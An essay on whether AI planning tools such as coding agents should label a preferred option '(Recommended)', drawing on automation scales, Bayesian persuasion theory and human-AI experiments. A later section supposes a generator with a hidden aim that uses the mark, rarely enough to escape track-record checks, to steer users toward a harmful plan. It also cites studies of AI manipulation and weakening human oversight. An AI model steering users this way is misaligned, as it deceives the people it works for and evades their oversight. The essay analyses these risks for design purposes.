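# Whether AI plan generators should mark a preferred option

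## What it means for a planning system to mark an option

AI systems that plan work for people often propose several options and leave the choice to a human. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits software, to restructure a slow database. The agent offers three options: split the largest table, keep the tables and add indexes, or move old records into an archive. A line under each option states its main drawback. Only the first option has "(Recommended)" after its name.

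Whether to show that word is a harder design question than it looks. A programmer who sees it immediately learns something about the three plans that she might not have worked out alone, but she may also stop comparing them because the comparison looks finished.

A *plan generator* is an AI system that proposes one or more courses of action for a human, the *decision-maker*, to choose from. Its *ranking* is its ordering of the options from best to worst, whether or not anyone sees it. A *mark* is any visible sign that the system prefers one option, where "prefers" means only that the system ranks that option higher. The decision-maker exercises *independent judgment* when she chooses without knowing which option the system prefers.

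### Who compares the plans in an open agency

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes *open agency*, a design in which separate AI systems propose, compare and carry out plans under human direction. He offers it as an alternative to what he calls the unitary-agent frame, which is the starting point for much thinking about AI risk. In that frame, one powerful system has its own goals, makes plans that humans may be unable to read, and acts on them without anyone picking from a list.

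In Drexler's outline, a human states the goal as a prompt, and a range of generative models (systems that can turn one request into many different outputs) write plans for reaching it. Selection follows, with the help of "diverse, independent comparison and evaluation mechanisms". Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the results and guide revisions. Drexler has large jobs in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he points out that people already use AI this way for mundane ones such as travel planning, where the system's only action in the world is to make reservations.

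Generating plans takes few resources in this design, and most plans are discarded. Drexler assigns the choice of which few to keep to a role separate from the generator's. The coding agent in the database case fills both roles, since it wrote the three options and attached the label. Drexler adds that his architecture describes roles, and that one large model could in principle fill any or all of them. A second call to the same model, with instructions only to compare, would therefore technically satisfy the scheme, but how independent its comparison would be depends on what the two calls have in common.

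Drexler leaves open what the human sees. Critics that "help select proposals" could return a single winner, scores, or a list of objections to each plan with no verdict. He wants plan descriptions to be readable and suggests discarding plans with poor explanations, which is about as close as he gets to a rule about what to display. He also doesn't forbid a generator from attaching its own opinion to what it proposes. An open agency fits his description whether or not it prints "(Recommended)", so the model alone can't settle whether to mark an option.

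### Forms of marking, from weak to strong

A plan generator can show its preference without using the word "recommended". One way to sort the methods is by how much the decision-maker has to do to choose a different option.

The weakest way to mark a preferred option is to list it first without comment. Every list has an order, so readers can't tell whether a given one means anything. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) gives an example in which a travel assistant asks a user about interests, season and budget, then proposes Portugal, Greece and Slovenia, numbered one to three. Portugal may come first because it is the best fit, or only because the list had to start somewhere.

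A planning system can score each option, for example giving one 8 out of 10 and another 7. Unlike a label, scores show the reader the size of the gap, but she still has to decide which option to prefer, and she may think a one-point gap is too small to matter. If the system instead labels one option as preferred, she can still choose another option, but she would be going against the system's advice.

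When the system preselects an option, leaving the selection unchanged starts to count as choosing it. The cursor is already on that option, and pressing Enter accepts it. In the most extreme case, the system shows a single plan with no alternatives. If the decision-maker rejects it, she must ask for another or come up with one herself.

Engineers had terms for these differences long before coding agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles, and that work produced a scale of automation that runs from complete human control to complete computer control. Other fields adopted it. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998), for instance, used a ten-level scale for decisions and the selection of actions. In the familiar wording,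 a computer at level 2 offers all the alternatives, at level 3 narrows them to a few, at level 4 suggests one, and at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves.

| Form of mark | What the decision-maker sees | Nearest level | What choosing otherwise takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Preferred option first, no comment | 3 | Picking a lower line |
| Score | A number beside each option | Between 3 and 4 | Picking a lower number |
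| Label | "(Recommended)" after one name | 4 | Going against stated advice |
| Preselected choice | One option already ticked | Between 4 and 5 | Changing the selection before confirming |
| Single plan | One plan to approve or refuse | 5 | Refusing, then finding an alternative |

The placement in the table is a judgment, and the in-between entries show that the fit is loose. Even an unmarked list is already some way up the scale, because the agent has chosen which plans to include. There are far more than three ways to restructure a database, so an agent that shows three has left out most of them, and removing the label doesn't let the programmer see the rest.

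James Taylor (2011) objected that the scale distinguishes between acting automatically, asking permission and allowing a veto only once the alternatives have been narrowed to one. He repeatedly encountered systems that kept several alternatives, including a preferred option. Some showed every option and marked the preferred one. Others also showed every option but would act on the preferred one unless someone stopped them, and still others acted first and let the user switch afterwards. The revised wording on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, partly answers this objection. Its level 4 reads "Computer suggests options and proposes one of them", which fairly describes the database list. The rest of the objection still holds, because a single scale combines the choice of how many options to keep visible with the separate choice of what happens if the human does nothing.

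A later framework sorts automation by the stage of thinking it supports: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used it to design three aids for people supervising a simulated life-support system. The first diagnosed the fault and left the operator to plan a response. The second added a list of recommended actions, and the third carried out those actions once the operator confirmed. The line about costs under each database option supports the programmer's analysis. Adding "(Recommended)" also supports her decision, which moves the tool into a later stage without changing the facts on the screen.

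### What a mark does

First, a mark shows the decision-maker which plan the system ranked highest. How useful that is depends on how often the top-ranked plan is the best one for her purposes, and on whether the system had grounds for its ranking that she lacked. A coding agent that has just read every file that touches the database may well have such grounds. But the mark doesn't show why the plan ranked first or by how much, so a near tie looks the same as a clear win.

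A mark also directs attention. The programmer is likely to read the marked plan first and then to read the others as departures from it. Manzey and colleagues distinguish several routes by which people come to follow an automated aid that is wrong, and two of them concern attention. In one, people check the other available information incompletely or skip it. In the other they do open the contradicting information and fail to take it in, which the paper likens to looking without seeing. If that carries over to lists of plans, keeping the alternatives on the screen offers less protection than a designer might hope, because a person can scroll through all three and still have considered only one. (How often such things happen is a matter for the experiments on recommendations.)

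A mark also saves effort. In the life-support simulation, verifying most diagnoses meant opening two to four specific readings, each of which was hidden until the operator clicked on it and then stayed visible for ten seconds. Participants with an automated aid reported a lower workload than those who did everything by hand. Comparing three database designs properly takes much more work than four clicks, so the possible saving is larger. This benefit is hard to separate from the loss of attention, because much of the saving comes from checks that the person no longer makes. Whether skipping them is sensible depends on how good the mark is and how serious a mistake would be.

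Last, a mark gives the programmer who follows it an excuse if the plan fails. Suppose the restructuring goes badly and the company loses a day of orders. If she took the recommended option, she can point to the recommendation, but if she took the third option, she has to explain why she thought she knew better. The mark makes one option safer for her to choose without making the plan any better, and it would do so even if the system had picked that option at random.

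The strength of these effects depends on the form of marking. Ordering the options steers attention but gives hardly any cover against blame, because nobody can point to the top line of a list and call it advice. Scores give the most information. Presenting a single plan saves the most effort, but it removes the material the decision-maker would need to disagree. People arguing about "showing the preference" can therefore easily misunderstand each other, with one side thinking of a column of scores and the other of an Approve button.

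### What coding agents do now

Coding agents are useful for examining current practice because some of their instructions are public and many have a *plan mode*, in which the agent studies the code and works out an approach before changing anything. GitHub (2026) announced a plan mode for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, along with a tool called ask_user that lets the agent ask follow-up questions and get the user's input on design decisions. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a tool, also called ask_user, that can present the user with options.

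Rao's *Feat: request user input tool*, a code change of 19 January 2026, lets OpenAI's agent, Codex, ask the user questions in the middle of a task. Codex can ask one to three questions at a time, and any question with options must have two or three that are mutually exclusive. The change includes this instruction to the model: "Put the recommended option first and suffix its label with '(Recommended)'." The wording comes from a third party's public copy of the Codex code, where the change is numbered 9472, and OpenAI may have reworded the instruction since.

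Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar rule. The wording also comes from a third party and not from Anthropic; it appears in *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's source. The model is to put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label, but the rule begins with a condition: "If you recommend a specific option". Rao's text presupposes a recommended option, so a model that follows it to the letter has to pick a favourite even when it has no good ground for one. The Claude Code rule allows a list without a mark, and a user who knew about the rule could read something into the absence.

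According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude, the underlying model, can ask one to four questions at a time with two to four options each, and does so especially often in plan mode, before it proposes a plan. According to *Seeing like an agent*, an April 2026 Anthropic post by Thariq Shihipar, the team built a tool for these questions because answering them in plain text seemed to take users unnecessarily long. Two earlier attempts failed. The model first attached questions to a finished plan, but the user's answers could contradict the plan. It then wrote questions in a special text format, but sometimes left out options. The dedicated tool helped to ensure that users got more than one option, which suggests that the model doesn't reliably present alternatives unless the software requires it to.

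At the end of planning, the same product seems to have gone to the other extreme. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, quotes the instructions that the feature adds to the model's context. Under these instructions, the model works to understand the request, designs an approach and reviews it, and in the final phase it must "Include only your recommended approach, not all alternatives". The user then sees this one plan and approves it or doesn't, which is level 5 on the scale. The wording again comes from an outside developer's account, which describes the program as of December 2025.

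Under these instructions, a Claude Code user could meet both ends of the range in one session. If the model asked her to choose between approaches, she saw a list, perhaps with one option marked. If it chose without asking, she saw only the approach it had picked. Whether the model asked therefore shaped her choice more than the mark did.

The text beside a mark also affects how much weight the mark carries, and these tools leave little room for that text. Rao's change limits an option's label to five words and its description to one short sentence on the impact or tradeoff. Tzolov's version of the question tool, written for Java programmers, likewise gives every option a description of its implications. But users may not see the full descriptions. In *Structured Input Showdown*, a developer gave several coding tools fixed questions, some with option descriptions of over a hundred words,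 and examined the output. Claude Code abbreviated the long descriptions, and Codex often reduced them to keywords. This is one developer's benchmark, and it tested long texts on purpose. Still, when a tool cuts a paragraph about tradeoffs to a keyword but keeps "(Recommended)" intact, the user has little besides the mark on which to base a choice.

In Rao's format, an option has a machine-readable value, a label and a description, but no separate field for the recommendation, so the mark is part of the label's text. Claude Code's rule also puts the mark in the label. Anthropic's documentation leaves it to outside developers who build on Claude to display the options in their own applications, and an application that prints the labels unchanged also prints the mark. A developer who wants to hide the mark has to remove the word from the label and shuffle the options, because their order shows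 the same preference.

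## The case for marking the preferred option

If a developer deletes "(Recommended)" and shuffles the options, the programmer can't see which one the coding agent preferred and has to repeat a comparison the agent has already made. The case for marking the preferred option starts with avoiding this repeated work, and a theorem supports it.

### Why an ideal reasoner wants the ranking

An ideal reasoner here knows how reliable each source of evidence is, uses Bayes' rule to update her probabilities on new evidence, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when such a person should prefer one source of evidence to another, whatever decision she faces. His result uses the idea of a *garbling*. One source is a garbling of another if you could produce its readings from the other's by adding noise or discarding information,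 without observing the world again. For example, a blurred photocopy is a garbling of the original page. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates the result as saying that garbling can lower the expected value of a decision but never raise it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed an earlier restriction to experiments with a finite number of outcomes.

With the ranking, the programmer can expect to choose at least as well as she would from her own analysis alone, for any three plans and any view of what makes a good database. Her analysis alone is a garbling of her analysis and the ranking together, since it is what remains when the ranking is deleted. If the ranking doesn't help her, she can ignore it and choose the plan she would have chosen anyway.

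This result is closely related to Good's theorem, I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. The proof assumes, among other things, that the evidence is free and that looking at it doesn't change how any of the options would turn out. A one-word label seems to meet both conditions, since it takes a second to read and doesn't alter the database. But it might still change how carefully the programmer reads the other plans, which worries people who would leave the options unmarked.

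### What the ranking is worth

Blackwell's result guarantees that the ranking won't harm an ideal reasoner, but not that it will help. A small example illustrates the possible gain.

There are three plans, A, B and C. Exactly one is best, and each is equally likely to be the best. The plan generator ranks the best plan first 80% of the time. The programmer, working alone, finds it 60% of the time. When either is wrong, the two wrong plans are equally likely to be chosen, so the generator ranks each wrong plan first 10% of the time and the programmer picks each one 20% of the time. Their errors are also independent, so whichever plan is best, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

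These figures are invented but plausible. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, cites an experiment by J. Li and colleagues on diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans. Experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI system 80%.

Suppose the generator marks A and the programmer had settled on B before seeing the mark. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives the rule for combining a signal from an adviser with one from a private source. The updated probability of each possible state of the world is its prior probability multiplied by the chance of each signal in that state, rescaled so that the results add up to one. The three priors here are equal, so they cancel out.

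| If the best plan is | Chance the generator marks A | Chance the programmer picks B | Chance of both | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 67% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 25% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 8% |

She should switch to A. The same calculation applies to every disagreement, so an ideal reasoner with these figures always ends up with the marked plan and is right 80% of the time. Without the mark, she is right 60% of the time. Hiding the ranking therefore lowers her accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, though a less than ideal reasoner would lose less. In a hundred choices, she and the generator disagree 48 times. The generator is right in 32 of those, she is right in 12, and neither is right in the other 4, so following the mark gives her 20 more correct choices.

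Her own analysis is still useful, though it never changes the final choice. In the other 52 cases her choice matches the generator's, and that plan is best 92% of the time. For a migration that is hard to undo, the difference between 92% and 67% could determine whether she runs a trial on a copy of the data first. She can tell which case she is in only if she sees the ranking and has her own view to compare it with.

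*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a general measure of what a signal adds to the decisions someone already makes. The measure is the best payoff anyone could get from the signal and the decisions together, minus the best payoff from the decisions alone. By this measure, the ranking adds 20 points to the programmer's choices. Her choices add nothing to the ranking, because combining the two yields at most 80%, which the ranking already achieves alone. This zero comes from a simplification in the example, which lets her contribute only a pick, whereas a real programmer usually also knows how sure she is and what the company wants.

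### When naming one plan is enough

Another argument comes from *information design*, the part of economics that studies what evidence to show someone who will then act on it. Under certain conditions, a bare "(Recommended)" is a perfect substitute for scores, forecasts and reasons. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this in a model where a sender decides what evidence will reach a receiver and can't distort it afterwards. The sender can replace any signal, however elaborate, with a recommended action that the receiver always follows, and get the same results.

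In the proof, a single message, "choose A", replaces every message that would have led the programmer to choose plan A. She now knows less, because she can't tell which of the original messages it replaced. But A was her best choice after each of them, so it is still her best choice when she knows only that it was one of them. She therefore acts as she would have before, and the outcomes are the same.

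Suppose the generator's 80% accuracy in the running example is an average over clear cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and equally common close cases, where it is right 65% of the time. With a score, the programmer would know which kind of case she has. But when she disagrees with the mark in a close case, the marked plan is still more likely to be right than hers (0.130 to 0.105, by the same multiplication as before), so she follows the mark in both kinds of case. The score is accurate and she may well like having it, but her accuracy is 80% with or without it.

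Suppose her 60% is also an average. In half of the cases she knows the relevant part of the system and is right 85% of the time. In the other half she is close to guessing and is right 35% of the time. She knows which situation she is in, but the generator doesn't have that information. Whether she knows the relevant part of the system is unrelated to whether the case is clear or close.

| What the programmer sees | Accuracy if she can't tell when she is right | Accuracy if she knows when she is sure |
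|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 60% | 60% |
| The mark alone | 80% | 82.5% |
| The mark and a score | 80% | 85% |

With only the mark, she should keep her own choice when she is sure and otherwise follow the mark. With the score she can do better, because she will give way even when she is sure if the score clearly favors the other option. The mark loses 2.5 points because it now appears both when a well-informed programmer should follow it and when she shouldn't. The proof assumed that all the messages the mark replaces would lead to the same action, which is no longer true.

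Kamenica and Gentzkow write that their result still holds when the receiver has private information. This is true of their claim about which beliefs a sender can produce, but not of the literal version in which the message names a single action, because the receiver's choice now depends on something the sender can't see. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) solves this by making the message an *action plan*, which states what each type of receiver should do. In the example, two such messages can fully replace the score: "take A" and "take A unless you are sure of another". A coding agent could print either, although the second is hard to fit in the five words that Codex allows for a label.

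Private values are harder to handle. Suppose the programmer wants a quick repair because she knows the company will replace the whole system next year, but the generator has ranked the plans by how well they will last. Murra-Anton and colleagues treat such differences as types too, so a complete recommendation would be "split the table if this has to last, and add indexes if it doesn't". That works with two possible priorities, but with a dozen the recommendation becomes a description of the tradeoffs, and the generator might as well provide that instead.

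The principle also requires that if plan A is the best choice under two different beliefs, it is the best choice under every mixture of them. Otherwise, a pooled message could lead the receiver to choose a different plan. Anyone who maximises expected value meets this condition, but people who reason about probabilities in a biased way may not. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) notes that the principle can fail for such people, but proves that it holds for the particular bias it studies.

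In the database list, a mark can give the programmer a surprising share of what a fuller report would tell her, though it may not be all she needs, and it takes almost no space. The one-line descriptions remain beside it, so if she knows about next year's replacement, she can still see that one plan is quicker.

### Hiding a preference the system has

If the agent has ranked three plans but the screen presents them as equals, the screen misleads the programmer about what the software has worked out. This argument for marking the preferred option doesn't depend on accuracy.

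The closest thing to a classic statement of this view is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. In his account, an *agent* calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given the data it has, and then carries out that action. A *tool* does the same calculation and then summarises it for the user, including the best action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that would also score well. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another.

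Karnofsky's tool routinely marks its preferred option. He thought tools safer than agents partly because an instruction to summarise gives a program no reason to mislead anyone. He accepted that such a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but the user would at least see the calculation behind the ranking. A program that calculated a preferred option but left it out of the summary would lose some of that advantage.

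Still, Karnofsky was comparing tools with systems that act on their own. He didn't discuss a tool that lists several good actions without marking the best, so he supports the argument only by extension. His account also assumes that the program scores the options in a separate step, which he believed, without much confidence, is how intelligence naturally works. A language model that writes three options and a label in one stream of text may never score them. If it has no ranking before it writes the label, leaving out the label doesn't hide one.

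If an agent prefers one plan, removing the label doesn't remove the preference's influence. The preference may already have affected which plans the agent listed and how favorably it described each one. Without a "(Recommended)" label beside plan A, a programmer has no reason to allow for that preference when reading A's flattering description. Marking the preferred plan also leaves a record, so after fifty migrations a team can count how often the marked plan worked out. That is hard to do if nobody saw or logged the preference.

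The charge of concealment is much weaker against a tool that tells users it is withholding its ranking and will show it on request, because a programmer using it knows the ranking exists and can ask for it.

### The cost of comparing plans

Comparing plans takes time, and the programmer's time costs money. Suppose she needs three hours to read three migration plans. In the basic version of the example, she chooses correctly 60% of the time if she reads them without the mark, and 80% of the time if she follows the mark, which takes a second. If she reads the plans and also has the mark, she gets a better idea of how confident to be, which may or may not be worth the three hours. Economists use the term *rational inattention* for deciding on incomplete information when complete information isn't worth the time or money needed to get it.

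Hiding the ranking does more harm as plan generators improve. If a later generator put the best plan first 95% of the time and the programmer still picked it only 60% of the time, hiding the ranking would make her up to 35 percentage points less likely to choose the best plan. When she and the generator disagreed, she would be right only about 7% of the time. The plans would probably be longer too. Few people could compare three proposals for building a factory, the sort of job Drexler has in mind for an open agency, without some indication of where to start.

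If the generator is right 95% of the time and the programmer 60%, the argument for marking also supports letting the generator decide alone, which its supporters don't want. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar point in a mathematical model. If AI systems keep improving and people get no better at using their advice, letting the AI decide alone eventually gives the best decisions. A defender of marking can answer that the programmer knows things about the company that the generator doesn't, and that somebody has to authorise changes to the company's data. These are good reasons to keep her in charge, but they don't justify making her do the whole comparison unaided.

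### People who override good advice

There is a good deal of evidence that users follow AI advice too little as well as too readily. People who oppose marks usually fear the second. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments, most of them with older, non-generative AI. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination did worse when the AI was the stronger partner and better when the human was.

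The same three researchers have since built a pipeline of AI agents that repeats the exercise on experiments with generative AI and updates itself as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. So more capable AI hasn't closed this gap, at least on average. The results vary enormously between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the pipeline.

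When the AI is stronger and the person could adopt its answer, the pair can do worse than the AI alone only if the person rejects more right answers than wrong ones. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 with stronger AI systems fit that description. Other shortfalls don't by themselves prove that people overrode correct advice. A writing task may have no single right answer to override, and when the human is the better partner, the pair can fall short because the person accepted the AI's mistake.

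They also fit the running example. Suppose the programmer follows the mark in some share of the cases where she disagrees with it, but can't tell in which of them it is right. Her accuracy is then 60% plus 20 points times that share. If she follows the mark in half of those cases, she is right 70% of the time, which is more often than she would be alone but less often than the generator. Rejecting the mark in the other cases loses some of its benefit, but she is never less accurate than she would be without it.

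In-Mind suggests several reasons for the stubbornness. The person responsible for a decision wants to contribute something, and simply approving the machine's answer feels wrong. People also underestimate how accurate the systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and they reject advice from an AI that they would accept from a human. If that is right, a faint mark, such as listing the preferred plan first without comment, may be the wrong compromise, because the people who most need the advice will ignore it. In-Mind recommends showing the system's confidence in plain categories such as low, medium and high, which would also distinguish clear cases from close ones, as a bare label does not.

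### What the argument assumes

All of this requires the system to honestly rank the plans by how well they serve the programmer. Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example shows what happens otherwise. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who wants convictions designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts because the model assumes she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor. She convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, even though she knows how the investigation was designed. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence.

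So an ideal judge neither gains nor loses from a self-interested adviser, and she avoids a loss only because she knows how the adviser chose the evidence. A programmer rarely knows that much about a coding agent. Suppose she believes its marks are right 80% of the time, but on her unusual database they are right 40% of the time. If she always follows them, her accuracy falls from 60% to 40% instead of rising to 80% as she expected.

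The argument also requires people to weigh the mark sensibly, though not perfectly, against what they already know. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that, for the form of bias in its model, extra information still leaves the receiver no worse off. Amin and colleagues reach a different conclusion for people who treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence, a mistake found in experiments. If the human and the AI share little evidence, the human still gains from the advice. If they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse than no advice would, so it is better to withhold it until the AI improves. If they share most of it, assisting the human is never the best arrangement. A programmer and a coding agent that have both relied on the same outdated design document could easily agree on the wrong plan, and she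 would mistake their agreement for the 92% kind.

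## The case for leaving options unmarked

People who would leave the options unmarked think a mark can help a programmer end up with the best plan more often while making her much worse at noticing when the coding agent has put the wrong plan first. Supporters of marking count the first effect, but catching the agent's mistakes is also part of her job.

### Catching the generator's errors

In the running example, the generator is right 80% of the time and the programmer, on her own, 60%. So in a hundred choices, the generator ranks a wrong plan first 20 times.

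Suppose she chooses from an unmarked, shuffled list while the software saves its ranking to a file. Someone later compares her choice with the top-ranked plan and looks again if they differ. When the generator has put a wrong plan first, she picks that plan 20% of the time and one of the other two 80% of the time. The comparison therefore catches 16 of the generator's 20 errors.

Now suppose she sees the mark first. In 70% of cases she adopts the marked plan without examining it, and in the other 30% she ignores the mark and judges alone. Her accuracy is 0.7 × 80% plus 0.3 × 60%, or 74%, which is 14 points higher than without the mark. But she can disagree with the generator only in the 30% of cases she judges herself. In those cases she disagrees with 80% of its wrong rankings, so she flags 0.3 × 80%, or 24%, of its errors overall, about 5 of the 20.

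A tool could also leave out the mark and keep no ranking. The user is then right 60% of the time and flags no errors, because there is no ranking to compare her choice with. A developer who simply deletes "(Recommended)" gets this result.

The last column of the table applies if, whenever her choice differs from the generator's, a trial on a copy of the database shows which plan is best.

| Arrangement | Her first choice is best | Generator's errors flagged | Disagreements per 100 choices | Final choice is best, after trials |
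|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark, ranking on file | 60% | 80% | 48 | 96% |
| Mark shown first | 74% | 24% | 14 | 85% |
| No mark, no ranking kept | 60% | 0% | None visible | 60% |

When the ranking is kept on file, the only mistakes left after the trials are the 4 cases in which she and the generator picked the same wrong plan, compared with about 15 mistakes when the preferred option is marked. Nearly all of those 15 are plans she adopted without examining them. Keeping the ranking on file requires 48 trials instead of 14. If the company never runs the trials, the flags are useless and the marked list gives better results.

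The 70% is an assumption, and real figures depend on the task. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI adviser that uses more than one kind of data. People corrected its wrong advice in roughly 40% of trials, which is higher than 24% but still far below 80%.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 35% of the time. With advice, they declined 1% of the time, or 7% if money was at stake. When a programmer admits she can't tell which plan is best, she alerts the company that it may need to ask somebody else.

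People's checks on AI plans may weaken as generators improve. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that as an AI system becomes more reliable, organisations have more trouble motivating people to oversee it and pay more to do so. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, tested ways to help judges who could see an answer from an AI they knew was usually right, and found that useful help is hard to design.

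Supporters of marking can reply that the 80% figure overstates how useful the programmer's disagreement is. Someone who picks among the three plans at random disagrees with 67% of the generator's wrong rankings, but also with 67% of its correct ones, so her disagreement doesn't help a reviewer find errors. The programmer in the example disagrees with only 40% of the correct rankings, which makes her disagreement informative, but it becomes less so with a much stronger generator. If the generator is right 95% of the time, she still disagrees with 80% of its errors, but out of 100 rankings that means 4 errors among 42 disagreements. A human who is much weaker than the generator therefore gives reviewers little help in finding errors, with or without a mark.

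How much this reply matters depends on the stakes. Running about ten trials to find one error is a waste of time for a search index, but it may be worthwhile for the only copy of a company's customer records.

### A lever for a planner with the wrong aims

Besides making accidental errors, a generator can rank plans by the wrong standard, perhaps because its developers trained it on a poor measure of success or because it has an aim that it doesn't reveal. Marking a preferred option then gives it an easy way to influence the outcome.

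Suppose such a generator aims to get a particular wrong plan adopted but describes all three plans honestly. If no plan is marked, the programmer picks that plan 20% of the time. If the generator marks it, she adopts it without examining it 70% of the time and picks it on her own in a fifth of the remaining cases. That makes 76% in total, nearly four times the chance without a mark.

Average accuracy wouldn't reveal that a generator occasionally misuses the mark. If it does so once in a thousand choices and otherwise behaves as before, the programmer's accuracy falls from 74% to 73.94%. Supporters of marking say it lets a team count how often marked plans work out, but that count would show nothing unusual. Yet that one choice could give an outside service access to the whole database. People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those of the people it works for,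 therefore don't find a good track record on routine choices very reassuring.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested how well warnings protect people against manipulative AI conversations. In 71.7% of cases, people who got no warning followed the recommendation the AI was steering them towards. The most effective warning, given during the conversation, lowered this only to 53.7%, and adding a step meant to make people stop and think appeared to weaken the effect. None of the warnings improved people's ability to flag the manipulation.

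The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute that first appeared in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

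The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but this made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

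The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered little, because participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

These results don't transfer neatly to marks. "(Recommended)" contains no checkable claims, so the study is better evidence about the text around a mark than about the mark itself. The persuasive effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But this fading helps little when a decision takes effect immediately, because a programmer who approves a migration can't undo it by changing her mind months later.

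A dishonest generator that can't mark a preferred option can still bias users through which options it lists and how it describes them. The case against marking is therefore strongest when some other safeguard keeps the list and descriptions fair. Without one, removing the mark only takes away the easiest way to steer users.

### When the generator explains its choice

Making the generator give reasons for its preferred option may not help the programmer catch a bad recommendation. Several recent experiments suggest that reasons attached to a recommendation can make people follow it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

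In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The table shows how much the AI's advice changed their accuracy.

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
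|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and its confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| The same with an explanation written by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanations raised accuracy overall because the AI was right five times out of six. The extra gain came from ordinary cases, and people did worse in the cases where a human check was supposed to help. If the same effects held for a less accurate AI, explanations would be worse than bare predictions once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published version.

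Xu and colleagues also gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, but it had little room to fall, since on their own they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. Still, medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which suggests that expertise gives some protection. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. A programmer who has never worked on this part of the database is closer to the non-expert.

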